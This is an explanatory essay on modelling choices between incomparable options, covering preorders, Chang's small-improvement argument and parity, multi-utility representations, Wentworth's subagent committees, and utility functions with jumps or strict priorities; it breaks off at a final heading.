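# Modelling human choice between incomparable options with several utility functions or with one discontinuous function

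## The problem of choosing between incomparable options

Decision theory studies how people choose and how they ought to choose. Its standard model of a chooser is a utility function, which assigns each option a real number, with higher numbers for more preferred options. This works well for a choice between £10 and £20, but less well for options that are good in different ways. Someone deciding between a career in law and a career in music may prefer neither and still not regard the two as equal. Philosophers and economists have argued since the 1950s about what such a person's preferences look like.

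People facing a hard choice between two outcomes often prefer neither but don't act as if they were indifferent, even though having no preference sounds like the same thing as indifference. *“incomparable” outcomes*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and decision-making, describes the difference. Indifferent people should be content to flip a coin, a tiny bonus added to either outcome should settle the matter, and they should feel no regret or doubt about the decision, least of all before any outcome has arrived. People facing hard choices often put off deciding until they have to, remain stuck when the bonus is added, and second-guess whatever they pick.

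The poster guessed that a person has several utility functions, parts of which do not translate well when combined into one. This idea was inspired by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's line about a utility function splintering into "a thousand shards of desire". The poster also guessed that the combined function has "some sort of discontinuity" at the incomparable outcomes, but was unsure how that would look on a graph. The post conflates these two hypotheses. Someone with several utility functions and no way to trade them off against each other may have no overall ranking of two outcomes, whereas a single function with a discontinuity gives every outcome a number and so ranks every pair. Some commenters instead attributed the indecision to ordinary uncertainty about which outcome is better.

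### Three verdicts or four

The truism is the weak point. One commenter replied that human preferences may form a preorder, a ranking that can leave some pairs of options unranked. The usual construction, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), starts from a single relation, "at least as good as". Asking whether each of two options is at least as good as the other gives four possible pairs of answers.

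| Is A at least as good as B? | Is B at least as good as A? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The person prefers A |
| No | Yes | The person prefers B |
| Yes | Yes | The person is indifferent |
| No | No | A and B are incomparable |

A preorder has to meet two conditions. Every option is at least as good as itself, and the relation is transitive: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Both conditions allow two options to be incomparable, meaning that neither is at least as good as the other. Preferences are complete when no two options are incomparable, so the person ranks every pair as better, worse or exactly equal. Preferences represented by a utility function are always complete, because given any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other.

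Someone who says "I prefer neither" may be indifferent between the options or find them incomparable. Indifference means the options are exactly equal, so any improvement to either one creates a preference, whereas incomparability can persist after an improvement. The same commenter compared this to the mathematician John Conway's theory of games, in which two games can be equal or incomparable depending on who wins a certain combination of them. If the games are equal, the slightest advantage to either player decides the combined game, but if they are incomparable, a range of handicaps may make no difference to who wins.

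Incomparability is also different from incommensurability, the lack of a common unit of measurement, although the two are easy to confuse. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2017) points out in *Hard Choices* that a lifetime achievement is plainly better than a slice of apple pie, even though no common unit measures how much each contributes to a person's well-being.

A gap in someone's preferences does not have to be permanent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of gap: those the person could close in exactly one way, those the person could close in several ways, and those that nothing will close. A person who cannot say whether the loss of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda may have a permanent gap. If a gap can be closed in only one way, the person may already have a complete ranking that they have not yet worked out, and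 a utility function would describe them well enough once they had reflected.

### The small-improvement test

How could anyone tell an incomparable pair from an equal one? Reluctance to flip a coin is weak evidence, since people have all sorts of feelings about coins, and doubt afterwards may come from not knowing how things will turn out. The small bonus is much better evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) traces its use on preferences to Leonard Savage in 1954 and to Duncan Luce, who in 1958 credited the idea to Howard Raiffa. Joseph Raz later applied it to a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, and *Share the Sugar* (2024) has a recent version in which a woman could become an artist or a banker. Chang, who named it the Small Improvement Argument, works through it with dessert:

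1. Someone tastes a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie, and judges that neither tastes better.
2. The cook adds whipped cream to the pie. The taster judges the pie with cream better than the pie without.
3. The taster compares the pie with cream to the sorbet, and again judges that neither tastes better.
4. The plain pie and the sorbet were therefore not equally tasty. If they had been, anything better than the pie would also have been better than the sorbet.

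If a utility function *u* has *u*(pie) = *u*(sorbet) and *u*(pie with cream) > *u*(pie), then *u*(pie with cream) > *u*(sorbet). The third judgement contradicts this, so no utility function fits all three judgements. Chang cites survey work by Messerli and Reuter suggesting that people make such judgements.

The improvement has to be large enough to notice. If someone lined up a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last, no drinker could taste the difference between neighbouring cups, though anyone could tell the first from the last. A drinker's indifference to one extra grain shows only that the sense of taste is imprecise. To avoid this problem, Chang keeps improving the pie (two dollops, some cinnamon) until the taster is sure it is better.

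She also chose taste on purpose. People have a good deal of authority over what tastes better to them right now, so ignorance is a poor explanation of the verdict. Ignorance is harder to rule out when the choice is between careers. Her doctoral thesis, *Incomparability and Practical Reason* (Chang, 1997), describes a person who judges a legal career neither better nor worse than a philosophical one, and who still judges so after $1,000 a year is added to the lawyer's salary. Chang concedes that such a judgement could be reasonable and still wrong, since philosophy may have been the better career and the person may have undervalued philosophical insight.

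She repairs the argument by imagining a long series of legal careers, each paying a dollar more than the last, running from one clearly worse than philosophy to one clearly better. If one of the two careers always had to be better, a single dollar would at some point make the legal career better than philosophy instead of worse. As she says, that is hard to believe. But a defender of complete preferences can accept that such a dollar exists and say that nobody knows which one it is. The argument is strong against the idea that people experience their preferences as complete, but weaker against the idea that those preferences are complete.

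The test also relies on a logical assumption, transitivity. Someone who wants to keep completeness can describe the taster as indifferent between the sorbet and either pie, even though the taster judges the pie with cream better than the plain one. This description violates transitivity, which many theorists regard as a requirement of rationality and would be very reluctant to give up, but the three judgements alone do not determine which assumption to reject. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, derive the exact rationality conditions under which such arguments reveal incompleteness, and conclude that the arguments need not make rational choice impossible.

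### A fourth relation

Even if the test shows that the desserts are not equal, Chang denies that this makes them incomparable. In her 1997 thesis, and again in *The possibility of parity* (2002), she argues that being "on a par" is a fourth way for two things to compare, alongside "better", "worse" and "equally good".

Her explanation treats the difference between two options as having a direction and a size. When one option is better, the difference has some size and favours that option. When they are equally good, the difference has size zero and favours neither. When they are on a par, the difference has some size but favours neither. For example, sorbet and pie are about equally pleasant but in very different ways, since one is tart and cold and the other is sweet and warm. An extra spoonful of cream doesn't make them exactly equal, because the size of their difference was never close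 to zero. Truly incomparable options would have no overall difference, not even one of size zero.

Chang argues that options such as a career in philosophy and a career in law are comparable. She starts with a clear case, in which the legal career is dreadful (her example pays $7,000 a year for work on a drug-dealing corner in Detroit) and obviously comparable with the philosopher's. If the legal career were slightly improved in one respect, it would be odd if that alone made the comparison impossible. Enough of these improvements produce a normal legal career, which is therefore still comparable with philosophy. The argument resembles the old puzzle about how many hairs a man can lose before he is bald, in which a series of small steps also leads to a doubtful conclusion. Chang answers that comparability, unlike baldness, does not come in degrees.

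The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several critics of the chain. Joshua Gert and Erik Carlson think the three familiar relations are enough to define parity. John Broome thinks that in cases like these it is neither true nor false that one option is better, so the phenomenon is a kind of vagueness. Wlodek Rabinowicz accepts parity but explains it through preference, so that two options are on a par when a person may reasonably prefer either one to the other.

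This dispute has only a limited effect on a model of what people choose. A person who regards two options as on a par prefers neither and is not indifferent, which is all that incomparability means when applied to preferences. Parity does affect whether it makes sense to choose by tossing a coin. Chang thinks this is perfectly rational when options are equally good, but that when they are on a par, a person can create a reason for choosing one by committing to it. That would help explain why tossing a coin seems the wrong way to choose a career.

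### Preferences in the mind and preferences in choices

So far a preference has been a state of mind that the person could report before choosing. Economists often infer preferences from choices instead. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, call these mental and behavioral preferences, and give reasons to expect them to differ. In one of their examples, an employer receives the files of two candidates in alphabetical order and, as always, picks the one on top without reading the files. An observer concludes that the employer prefers that candidate. The employer's choices are consistent, but they carry no information about what the employer thinks of the candidates.

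Incomparable options pose a further problem, because a common way of inferring preferences excludes incomparability by definition. Under this method, X counts as at least as good as Y whenever a person picks X from a set that contains Y. If the person has to choose from every pair, every pair gets ranked, and the preferences look complete even if the person finds some options incomparable. A choice of A over B is equally compatible with a real preference for A, with indifference and a whim, and with incomparability and a completion rule, which is an extra rule for what to pick when a choice is forced.

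Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) note in *Choice, deferral, and consistency* that economic experiments usually force subjects to choose. In their own experiment, some subjects could pay to put off choosing. They repeat a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who went to a bookshop, found two attractive encyclopedias and bought neither, although he would happily have bought either if it had been the only one there. If the shop had made him choose, its sales record would show a preference.

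Experimenters can recover some of the lost information by letting people choose more than one option. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, showed 138 people 50 menus of gift-card pairs and let them select as many as they liked from each. Anyone who selected a whole menu could receive any item on it at random, which gave people a reason to leave out inferior ones. People selected both items on 16% of two-item menus. Of the 100 people whose choices came closest to maximising a utility function, 83% had at least one indifference that a single forced choice would have concealed. However, this interpretation assumes that people maximise utility. Someone who finds two gift cards incomparable might well select both and would then be counted as indifferent.

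*Indifference or indecisiveness?* (Eliaz and Ok, 2006) shows that choices can in principle distinguish indifference from incomparability if the theorist relaxes a standard consistency axiom. Suppose a person is willing to choose either plain pie or sorbet, and the waiter then also offers pie with cream, which the person prefers to plain pie. If the plain pie and the sorbet were equally good to them, they should now reject both. If the two were incomparable, they would reject the plain pie but might still choose the sorbet. Seeing this difference requires observing choices from several menus rather than a single forced choice between two options.

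### Two jobs

In an invented example, job A scores 8 on meaning and 3 on security, and job B scores 4 on meaning and 7 on security. An improved version of job A, "A plus x", scores 8 + x on meaning and 3 + x on security. Any positive x makes it better than A in both respects, but it still scores lower than B on security until x reaches 4.

A person who trades meaning against security at a fixed rate gives meaning a weight *w* and security a weight 1 − *w*. Job A is then worth 3 + 5*w* and job B is worth 7 − 3*w*. These are equal only when *w* is one half. Both jobs are then worth 5.5 and A plus x is worth 5.5 + x, so any improvement to A, however small, makes it better than B. At any other weight, the person already prefers one of the original jobs. But someone might prefer neither A nor B, agree that A plus 0.5 is better than A, and still not prefer it to B. No weight fits this person, and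 neither does any other utility function, because a function that gives A and B the same value and A plus 0.5 a higher value than A must also give A plus 0.5 a higher value than B.

There are four models of how this person might be choosing. In a multi-utility model, the person has several utility functions and prefers one job to another only if it scores higher on all of them. In a model with jumps or strict priorities, the person has a single complete ranking, but either the ranking changes abruptly at a threshold or one value decides the choice and the other only breaks ties. In an uncertain-utility model, the person has one utility function but does not know exactly what it is, or applies it with some random error each time. In a constructed-preference model, the person has no existing utility function and works out a preference only when faced with the choice.

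## Several utility functions that must agree

No single weight on meaning fits the person choosing between the two jobs. That person may still be sure, for example, that the weight should be from 0.3 to 0.7, but have no opinion about where in that range it should fall. In a multi-utility model, each weight in the range gives one of the utility functions that must agree, so the person doesn't have to settle on a single weight.

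### A range of exchange rates

Job A is worth 3 + 5*w* and job B is worth 7 − 3*w*, so A's lead over B is 8*w* − 4, which is positive only when *w* exceeds 0.5. A leads by 1.6 points when *w* is 0.7 and trails by 1.6 when *w* is 0.3. The jobs are incomparable because some functions rank A higher and others rank B higher.

Adding *x* to both of A's scores raises its value by *x* at every weight, because the weights on meaning and security add up to one. A's lead over B becomes 8*w* − 4 + *x*, which is smallest at *w* = 0.3, where it equals *x* − 1.6. An improvement of 0.5 makes A better than it was on every function, but A still trails B by 1.1 points at *w* = 0.3. A matches or beats B at every weight only if *x* is at least 1.6. The model reproduces all three judgements in the small-improvement test and keeps transitivity.

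The width of the range determines how large the improvement must be. For these two jobs, if the midpoint of the range is 0.5, A must improve by four times the width.

| Weights on meaning | Width of range | Improvement A needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 only | 0 | Any, however small |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 4 |

The top row is the ordinary model with one utility function. In the bottom row the person rules out no exchange rate, so A has to match B on security before it counts as better. Most people facing a choice like this are presumably somewhere between these two cases. They would not give up a meaningful career for a trivial gain in security, but they couldn't name the exact gain that would be enough. The best argument for the model is that it includes the limits people can find on reflection without including a precise exchange rate that they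 can't find.

A researcher could in principle find the lower end of the range by improving A until the person prefers it, and the upper end by doing the same with B. If the range ran from 0.3 to 0.6, A would still need 1.6 points but B would need only 0.8. The measured range can then be used to predict choices between other jobs. Suppose job C scores 9 for meaning and 2 for security, and job D scores 3 and 6. C's lead over D is 10*w* − 4, which runs from −1 to 3 as *w* goes from 0.3 to 0.7. C should therefore need an improvement of 1 point to be preferred, and D should need 3. Someone who needed very different improvements would not fit these weights, so this version of the model can turn out to be wrong.

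### The axioms behind the model

In general, the model uses a set *U* of utility functions, which do not have to come from weights. A is at least as good as B if and only if *u*(A) ≥ *u*(B) for every *u* in *U*. The person prefers A if no function ranks it lower and at least one ranks it higher. If every function gives A and B the same number, the person is indifferent, and if two functions rank them in opposite ways, A and B are incomparable. *A topological study for the existence of lower-semicontinuous Richter-Peleg multi-utilities* (Bosi, Estevan and Raventós, 2024) examines a stricter version, in which every function must rank a preferred option strictly higher. In the job example, the two versions differ only when *x* is exactly 1.6.

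Theorists first looked for a reason why preferences would take this form in choices between lotteries, meaning gambles with known probabilities. Expected utility theory ranks lotteries by their average utility, and its central theorem derives a single utility function from the axioms of completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), Aumann developed a parallel theory without completeness. He looked for one function that respects the preferences a person does have, giving a higher average to a preferred lottery and equal averages to two lotteries between which the person is indifferent. In a 1964 correction, Aumann acknowledged that one of the theorems was false as stated. It holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, or under a stronger version of one of the axioms.

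A person who maximises such a function never picks a lottery when a preferred one is available. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, calls this the main merit of Aumann's approach, but points out that a single function extends the person's preferences without characterising them. In the job example, the function with *w* = 0.5 meets Aumann's conditions. It assigns equal utility to A and B and a higher utility to A plus 0.5 than to B, so one can't tell from the function that the person finds both pairs incomparable.

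The remedy was to keep several numbers for each option. Ok (2002), in *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation*, did this with a list of utilities in place of a single one, for preferences that are "not too incomplete". Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, then solved the problem for lotteries, in a paper that a journal published in 2004. They showed that the standard axioms without completeness produce a set of utility functions, and that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its average utility is at least as high on every function in the set. Besides requiring "at least as good as" to be a preorder, they assume two things:

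- **Independence.** If lottery *p* is at least as good as *q*, then a gamble that gives *p* with some probability and otherwise *r* is at least as good as the same gamble with *q* in place of *p*.
- **Continuity.** If one sequence of lotteries approaches *p*, another approaches *q*, and each lottery in the first is at least as good as its counterpart in the second, then *p* is at least as good as *q*.

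The possible outcomes must also form a compact set, a technical condition that any finite list meets. The idea of using several utility functions is much older than the theorem. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of expected utility theory, wrote that dropping completeness would lead to "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility", a passage quoted in a 2002 draft of the paper circulated under the name Manolo. They thought this less satisfactory and didn't work it out.

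The proof represents preferences geometrically. If a person considers *p* at least as good as *q*, then the shift in probability between outcomes that turns *q* into *p* is acceptable to them. By independence, the same shift is acceptable from any other starting lottery. The acceptable shifts form a cone, since scaling one up or adding two together gives another acceptable shift. Continuity ensures that the cone includes its boundary. Any such cone is the intersection of a collection of half-spaces. Each half-space corresponds to a utility function and contains exactly the shifts that do not lower that function's average. If preferences are complete, every shift or its reverse is acceptable, so one half-space is enough (unless the person is indifferent to everything). If preferences are incomplete, the cone is narrower than a half-space, so at least two are needed.

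Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, finds the same strategy in several proofs in this literature and uses it to answer a question that Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok left open. For lotteries that each have finitely many possible outcomes, the corresponding theorem holds if the full list of outcomes is finite or countably infinite. It fails if the list is uncountable, but this has little bearing on someone choosing between two jobs.

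More than one set of functions can represent the same preferences. Multiplying a function in the set by a positive number or adding a constant to it makes no difference, as in ordinary expected utility theory. Including another function that is a weighted sum, with positive weights, of functions already in the set also makes no difference. Dubra and colleagues proved that two sets represent the same preferences exactly when these operations, together with taking limits, expand them into the same larger set. In the job example, every function in the range is a mixture of the two at the ends, with *w* = 0.3 and *w* = 0.7, and the function with *w* = 0.5 is their average. A theorist can therefore describe the same person with two functions or with infinitely many.

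Without lotteries, the conditions for a representation are even easier to meet. Evren and Ok (2011), in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, called them "surprisingly weak", except when the set of functions has to be finite. If the functions need not be continuous, every preorder has a multi-utility representation. To construct one, we can define a function for each option Z that gives 1 to every option at least as good as Z and 0 to all others. If A is at least as good as B, transitivity guarantees that A scores 1 on every function where B does. Conversely, if A scores at least as high as B on every function, it does so on the function for B. B scores 1 on that function, so A does too, which means that A is at least as good as B.

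The model is now a standard tool. For example, *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) uses it for both the members of a society and the planner who chooses for them. Each may reserve judgement when two of their own utility functions conflict.

### A committee with vetoes

In 2019 John Wentworth, a researcher who writes on LessWrong, gave the model a psychological interpretation in *Why Subagents?*. The post starts with an agent ordering pizza. The agent prefers any topping to plain cheese, and prefers pepperoni and mushroom together to either alone. Between pepperoni and mushroom it keeps whichever it already has, whereas an indifferent agent would swap freely. (Keeping what one has is a completion rule, and the preferences alone do not determine what the agent would order if it had no pizza.)

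Wentworth first tries a "weak" utility function, which is Aumann's idea without the lotteries. It orders the pizzas so that better ones come later and uses each pizza's position as its utility. Cheese gets 0, pepperoni 1, mushroom 2 and the combination 3, but swapping pepperoni and mushroom would work equally well. Wentworth objects that this treats the agent as having a hidden preference between the two toppings, when it may prefer to keep whichever one it already has.

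The agent is better described as a committee whose members each have their own utility function. One member wants only pepperoni and the other wants only mushrooms, and each vetoes any change that lowers its own utility. The committee accepts a swap from cheese to pepperoni because the mushroom member loses nothing. But the pepperoni member vetoes a swap from pepperoni to mushroom, and the mushroom member vetoes the reverse, so the committee keeps whichever of the two toppings it already has.

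The smallest number of utility functions that can represent an agent's preferences is called the preferences' order dimension, a concept from a 1941 paper by the mathematicians Ben Dushnik and Edwin Miller. For a finite list of options, it is the least number of complete rankings that all agree on exactly the comparisons the agent makes. The pizza example has order dimension two, since a single complete ranking would have to put one topping above the other.

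Adding toppings can increase the number of utility functions needed. *Finite multi-utility representable preferences and Pareto orderings* (Candeal, 2024) gives a six-option case that needs three functions. As an illustration, suppose the options are three pizzas with a single topping (pepperoni, mushroom or olives) and three pizzas with two of these toppings. The agent prefers each two-topping pizza to either of its own toppings alone, and makes no other comparisons. Pepperoni is then incomparable with mushroom-and-olive, so some function must rank pepperoni higher. That function must also rank mushroom and olives no higher than mushroom-and-olive, and the other two-topping pizzas at least as high as pepperoni. It therefore cannot also rank mushroom above pepperoni-and-olive, or olives above pepperoni-and-mushroom. Each of those rankings needs its own function, which makes three.

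The same reasoning explains why some preferences need infinitely many utility functions. Candeal describes an infinite list of options that works like a pizza menu with endless toppings, where a pizza with only one topping is incomparable with the pizza that has every topping except that one. Each topping needs its own utility function. For any finite list of options, a finite number of utility functions is enough.

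Wentworth is mainly interested in choices that depend on how someone got to where they are. A traveller might prefer New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. A theorist can remove the apparent inconsistency by splitting New York into two states, one for each route. The traveller cannot move between the two versions of New York, so they have no preference between them. More generally, a theorist can keep splitting states until preferences no longer depend on the path, and then represent them with a committee. Wentworth says financial markets work similarly. Traders accept only deals that do not make them worse off, and the distribution of wealth among them is a hidden state that affects what the market does next.

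Wentworth extends the model to humans through the usual argument for utility functions. Someone with circular preferences can pay for a series of trades and end up where they started, so evolution and competition should eliminate such preferences. But these pressures don't tend to eliminate path-dependence, and human behaviour looks highly path-dependent. Wentworth therefore proposes that people approximate a committee of utility maximisers, and sees this as a theoretical basis for the popular idea that a mind contains subagents with competing wants. He bets that a full scan of a human brain would be more likely to reveal several optimisers negotiating than a single one, though he has since changed his mind about whether such committees would stay deadlocked.

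### Whether the functions are agents

A committee can represent someone's preferences even if the person does not contain one, and very different committees can represent the same preferences. Wentworth's two members each care about one topping, but a committee whose members like both toppings and disagree about which is better could give the same result for every pair of pizzas. From worst to best, one member would rank them cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, both, and the other would rank them cheese, mushroom, pepperoni, both. Choices among the four pizzas therefore cannot show which committee is inside the agent, if either is. The members also do not have to correspond to distinct values. In the job example, the two functions at the ends of the range put weights of 0.3 and 0.7 on meaning. Neither is a subagent for meaning or for security, since each gives weight to both values.

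The same formula also applies when a person has no internal conflict. Leonetti interprets the functions as tastes that the person might have in future. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, review methods in which the gap is in an analyst's knowledge of a client's preferences. The analyst collects a few statements of preference from the client, keeps every model that fits them, and concludes that one option is "necessarily" preferred only if all of those models rank it at least as high. If the statements show only that the weight on meaning is between 0.3 and 0.7, the analyst does the same calculation as for the two jobs, even if the client knows that the weight is 0.6.

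Evren distinguishes two kinds of representation. The one in Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok resembles a coalition of individuals who approve a change only if it hurts none of them. Some of its functions may give two options the same value even though the person prefers one of them. For example, a function that counts only security gives the same value to job B and to a job with 8 for meaning and 7 for security, although the second is plainly better. Someone who followed that function alone could choose the worse job. Evren's alternative is closer to the idea of several selves. Every function gives the preferred option a higher value, so each corresponds to a way the person might actually choose, at least when the available lotteries include all mixtures of one another.

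However, the difference between the two depends on a technical condition. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok assume that "at least as good as" still holds in the limit when lotteries converge, whereas Evren assumes that a strict preference still holds after any sufficiently small change to the lotteries. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) notes that Evren's kind of condition is essentially incompatible with Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's approach when preferences are incomplete. No finite record of choices could show which condition a person satisfies, so it would be odd if the condition determined whether that person had several selves.

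Readers commenting on Wentworth's post also objected that a mind made of subagents need not have incomplete preferences, because the incompleteness comes from the unanimity rule. Three members with complete rankings of pepperoni, mushroom and olives might decide by majority vote instead. If the first ranks them in that order, the second ranks them mushroom, olives, pepperoni, and the third ranks them olives, pepperoni, mushroom, the majority prefers pepperoni to mushroom, mushroom to olives, and olives to pepperoni, which is a cycle. If the members instead add up their utilities, the committee has complete preferences and looks just like a single utility maximiser.

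The reverse also holds, because a rule can include a veto without any agent to cast it. Cailloux and Destercke give the example of a decision aid that scores options on three criteria. An option counts as at least as good as another if it does at least as well on two of the criteria, unless it trails by 2 points or more on any criterion. An option that scores 0, 0 and 2 is then incomparable with one that scores 1, 1 and 0. The first does better on only one criterion, while the second does better on two but trails by 2 points on the third. One person applying this rule would have incomplete preferences and no subagents. Wentworth accepted that the structure matters most, and pointed out that some systems, such as markets, behave like unanimous committees without looking like them.

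Another commenter worried that finding such a representation tells us very little about the mind, because every consistent set of preferences has one. For example, it can be built with one utility function per option, where each function shows only whether an outcome is at least as good as that option. Such functions are not plausible parts of a personality. Looser rules than unanimity can represent even more kinds of preferences. *Utility representation of an incomplete and nontransitive preference relation* (Nishimura and Ok, 2016) uses sets of sets of utility functions to represent preferences that need not be complete or transitive.

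*Time functions as utilities* (2009) applies the same mathematics to relativity theory, where there are no preferences. Events take the place of options, and the order depends on which events can influence which others. A time function gives each event a number that increases from cause to effect, just as a utility function gives higher numbers to better options. Under suitable conditions, the full set of time functions determines a version of the causal order. Events that cannot influence each other are incomparable, since different time functions put them in different orders. An order represented by several functions therefore need not combine the preferences of several agents.

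Wentworth replied that the representation rules out most possible patterns of behaviour, because they contain cycles and a unanimous committee cannot produce a cycle. He compared this to physics, where a force field has a potential energy only if the work needed to move between two points is the same along every route, and most conceivable fields fail that condition. The comparison is sound for a fixed list of options, but it is weaker if the theorist may add hidden states. If the state includes how many times someone has gone round a cycle, they never return to the same state, so their behaviour contains no cycle under that description. The model then rules out behaviour only if there is some independent limit on what counts as a state.

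The reply also separates behaviour from architecture. The committee can accurately describe what a person would and would not swap, whatever is going on in the person's head. The claim that the mind actually contains subagents needs further evidence. Wentworth conjectured that a mind built from subagents can change in many ways without developing wasteful cycles, whereas most changes to other designs would introduce them, so natural selection should improve minds with subagents more easily. This is a reason to look for subagents, but it doesn't show that people have them.

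The more testable suggestion is that each subagent in a person can usually veto decisions that directly affect what it cares about. Wentworth thought this was a good model of how people respond to trade-offs between sacred values, such as being offered money to betray a friend. But a person with no subagents who gives friendship strict priority over money would also refuse the offer. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to reverse the trade and ask the person to pay to save the friendship. A committee with a subagent for money would veto the payment, but a person with the strict priority would pay any amount.

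## One utility function with jumps or strict priorities

Someone who would not betray a friend for any sum, and would pay any sum to save the friendship, may never feel torn between friends and money. A single ranking settles every such choice, so this person does not need several utility functions. The post *“incomparable” outcomes* mentions a discontinuity that its writer could not picture on a graph, and a single function might also contain that discontinuity.

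### What a discontinuity looks like

If a job's utility is the average of its security and meaning scores, and meaning is fixed at 8, the graph of utility against security is a straight line that starts at 4 and rises by half a point for each point of security. If the person needs a security score of at least 5, perhaps to be sure of paying the rent, and adds a bonus of 5 to the utility of any job that reaches it, the line rises to just below 6.5 and then jumps to 11.5 at a security score of 5. The jump stays 5 points high however far one zooms in, because even a job with a security score of 4.999 gets no bonus.

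A kink is a point where the line bends without breaking. If each point of security up to 5 added one point of utility and each point after that added half a point, the line would become less steep at 5. A tiny change in security near a kink changes utility only slightly, whereas a tiny change at a jump can change it a lot.

We can show strict priority on a different graph, with meaning on the horizontal axis, security on the vertical axis, and each job as a point. If someone cares about the average of the two, we can draw lines through the jobs they find equally good. If someone gives security strict priority, they always prefer the more secure job, and meaning matters only when two jobs are exactly equally secure. No two points are equally good for this person, so the graph has no such lines.

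A jump in someone's preferences is also different from a gap in the available options, a distinction that *The Smooth Value of Lumpy Goods* takes from Fennell's work on "lumpiness". Supply is lumpy when a good is hard to divide, as with pets. Demand is lumpy when preferences are discontinuous, for example when utility jumps up at a certain quantity. An employer that offers only two salaries makes supply lumpy, even if the employee's utility rises smoothly with pay.

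### Minimum standards and refusals to trade

The best reason to believe in jumps is that many things people care about have thresholds. A salary either covers the rent or doesn't, and a candidate one mark short of a pass has failed. Someone with a threshold at 5 cares a lot about the difference between 4.9 and 5 but very little about the difference between 5 and 5.1. A fixed exchange rate between meaning and security can't reproduce that pattern.

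With the bonus, job A is worth 5.5 and job B is worth 10.5. Adding *x* to both of A's scores raises its utility to 5.5 + *x* while *x* is below 2, so the person still chooses B. When *x* reaches 2, A's security score reaches 5 and its utility jumps from just under 7.5 to 12.5, which is above B's. Someone who saw this person reject several improved versions of A might easily conclude that the two jobs were incomparable.

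The size of the bonus determines how firm the standard is. Among jobs with scores from 0 to 10, a bonus of 5 is just large enough to make the standard absolute, because the best job that misses it is worth slightly less than 7.5 and the worst job that meets it, with no meaning, is worth 7.5. If the bonus were only 2, enough meaning could make up for a job's falling short on security.

Jumps and strict priorities also seem to fit people's refusals to trade one value for another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two patterns that the philosopher James Griffin identified. In "trumping", even the smallest amount of one value outranks any amount of another. In "discontinuity", enough of one value outranks any amount of another. According to the encyclopedia, both patterns are compatible with measuring the two values on a single numerical scale.

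Griffin's second pattern doesn't require a jump. Suppose a friendship is worth 5 and *m* thousand pounds is worth 4*m*/(*m* + 1), which approaches 4 as the sum grows but never reaches it. No amount of money is then worth as much as the friendship, although the utility of money has no jumps or kinks. Sufficiently diminishing returns can produce the same refusal to trade as a jump would, so the refusal is weaker evidence for a jump than it first appears.

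A single function is also attractive because it lets a person compare any two jobs without a completion rule and keeps their preferences from going in a circle. With infinitely many jobs to choose from, there may still be no best one. For example, if the bonus required a security score above 5, and each extra point of security meant giving up two points of meaning, then 5.01 would be better than 5.1, 5.001 would be better still, and so on. But a person choosing between two careers has no reason to be stuck once they know their function.

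### Improving both options

A jump cannot explain incomparability, because a real-valued utility function ranks every pair of options, whether or not it has jumps. Such a function therefore cannot fully represent incomplete preferences, as Bosi and Zuanon note in *Continuity and continuous multi-utility representations of nontotal preorders*.

The ordinary small-improvement test can miss the difference between a jump and incomparability, because it improves only one option. In the bonus example, A plus 0.5 is no better than B, just as in the multi-utility model. But the person with the bonus already prefers B. A *two-sided improvement test* checks for this by improving each option in turn:

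1. Start with two options, A and B, between which the person reports no preference.
2. Improve A slightly to make A+. Check that the person prefers A+ to A, then ask whether they prefer A+ to B.
3. Return to the original A and improve B slightly to make B+. Check that the person prefers B+ to B, then ask whether they prefer B+ to A.

If the person really prefers neither A+ to B nor B+ to A, no utility function fits. Suppose one did. If *u*(A) ≥ *u*(B), then *u*(A+) > *u*(A) ≥ *u*(B), so the person prefers A+ to B. If instead *u*(B) ≥ *u*(A), the same reasoning shows that they prefer B+ to A. At least one of these inequalities must hold, so the person must prefer A+ to B or B+ to A. A jump can make a choice insensitive to improvements in the losing option, but it cannot leave the person without a preference both when A is improved and when B is improved.

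For the two jobs, the models give these results:

| How the person ranks jobs | Improvement A needs to beat B | Improvement B needs to beat A |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | Any, however small | Any, however small |
| Weights on meaning from 0.3 to 0.7 must agree | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| All weights from 0 to 1 must agree | 4 | 4 |
| Average score plus the bonus | 2 | None |
| Strict priority for security | 4 | None |

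If we improved only A, we couldn't distinguish the person with strict priority from the person whose weights can be anything from 0 to 1, since both need A to improve by 4. We can distinguish them by improving B.

The checks in steps 2 and 3 are necessary because some functions have flat stretches. Someone who cares only whether security reaches 5 does not consider a rise from 3 to 4 an improvement, so two jobs could remain tied after both changes without being incomparable.

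The test can also use forced choices instead of asking people how they feel. If a person picks B over A+ and also picks A over B+, no single ranking can fit both choices. It would have to put A at least as high as B+, B+ above B, B at least as high as A+, and A+ above A, which would put A above itself. Someone could also choose this way through carelessness or by changing their mind between choices, so a single instance would not prove much.

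A theorem by David Schmeidler implies that incomplete preferences may have to be discontinuous in some way, but a discontinuity alone does not make preferences incomplete.

### Strict priority has no real-valued utility function

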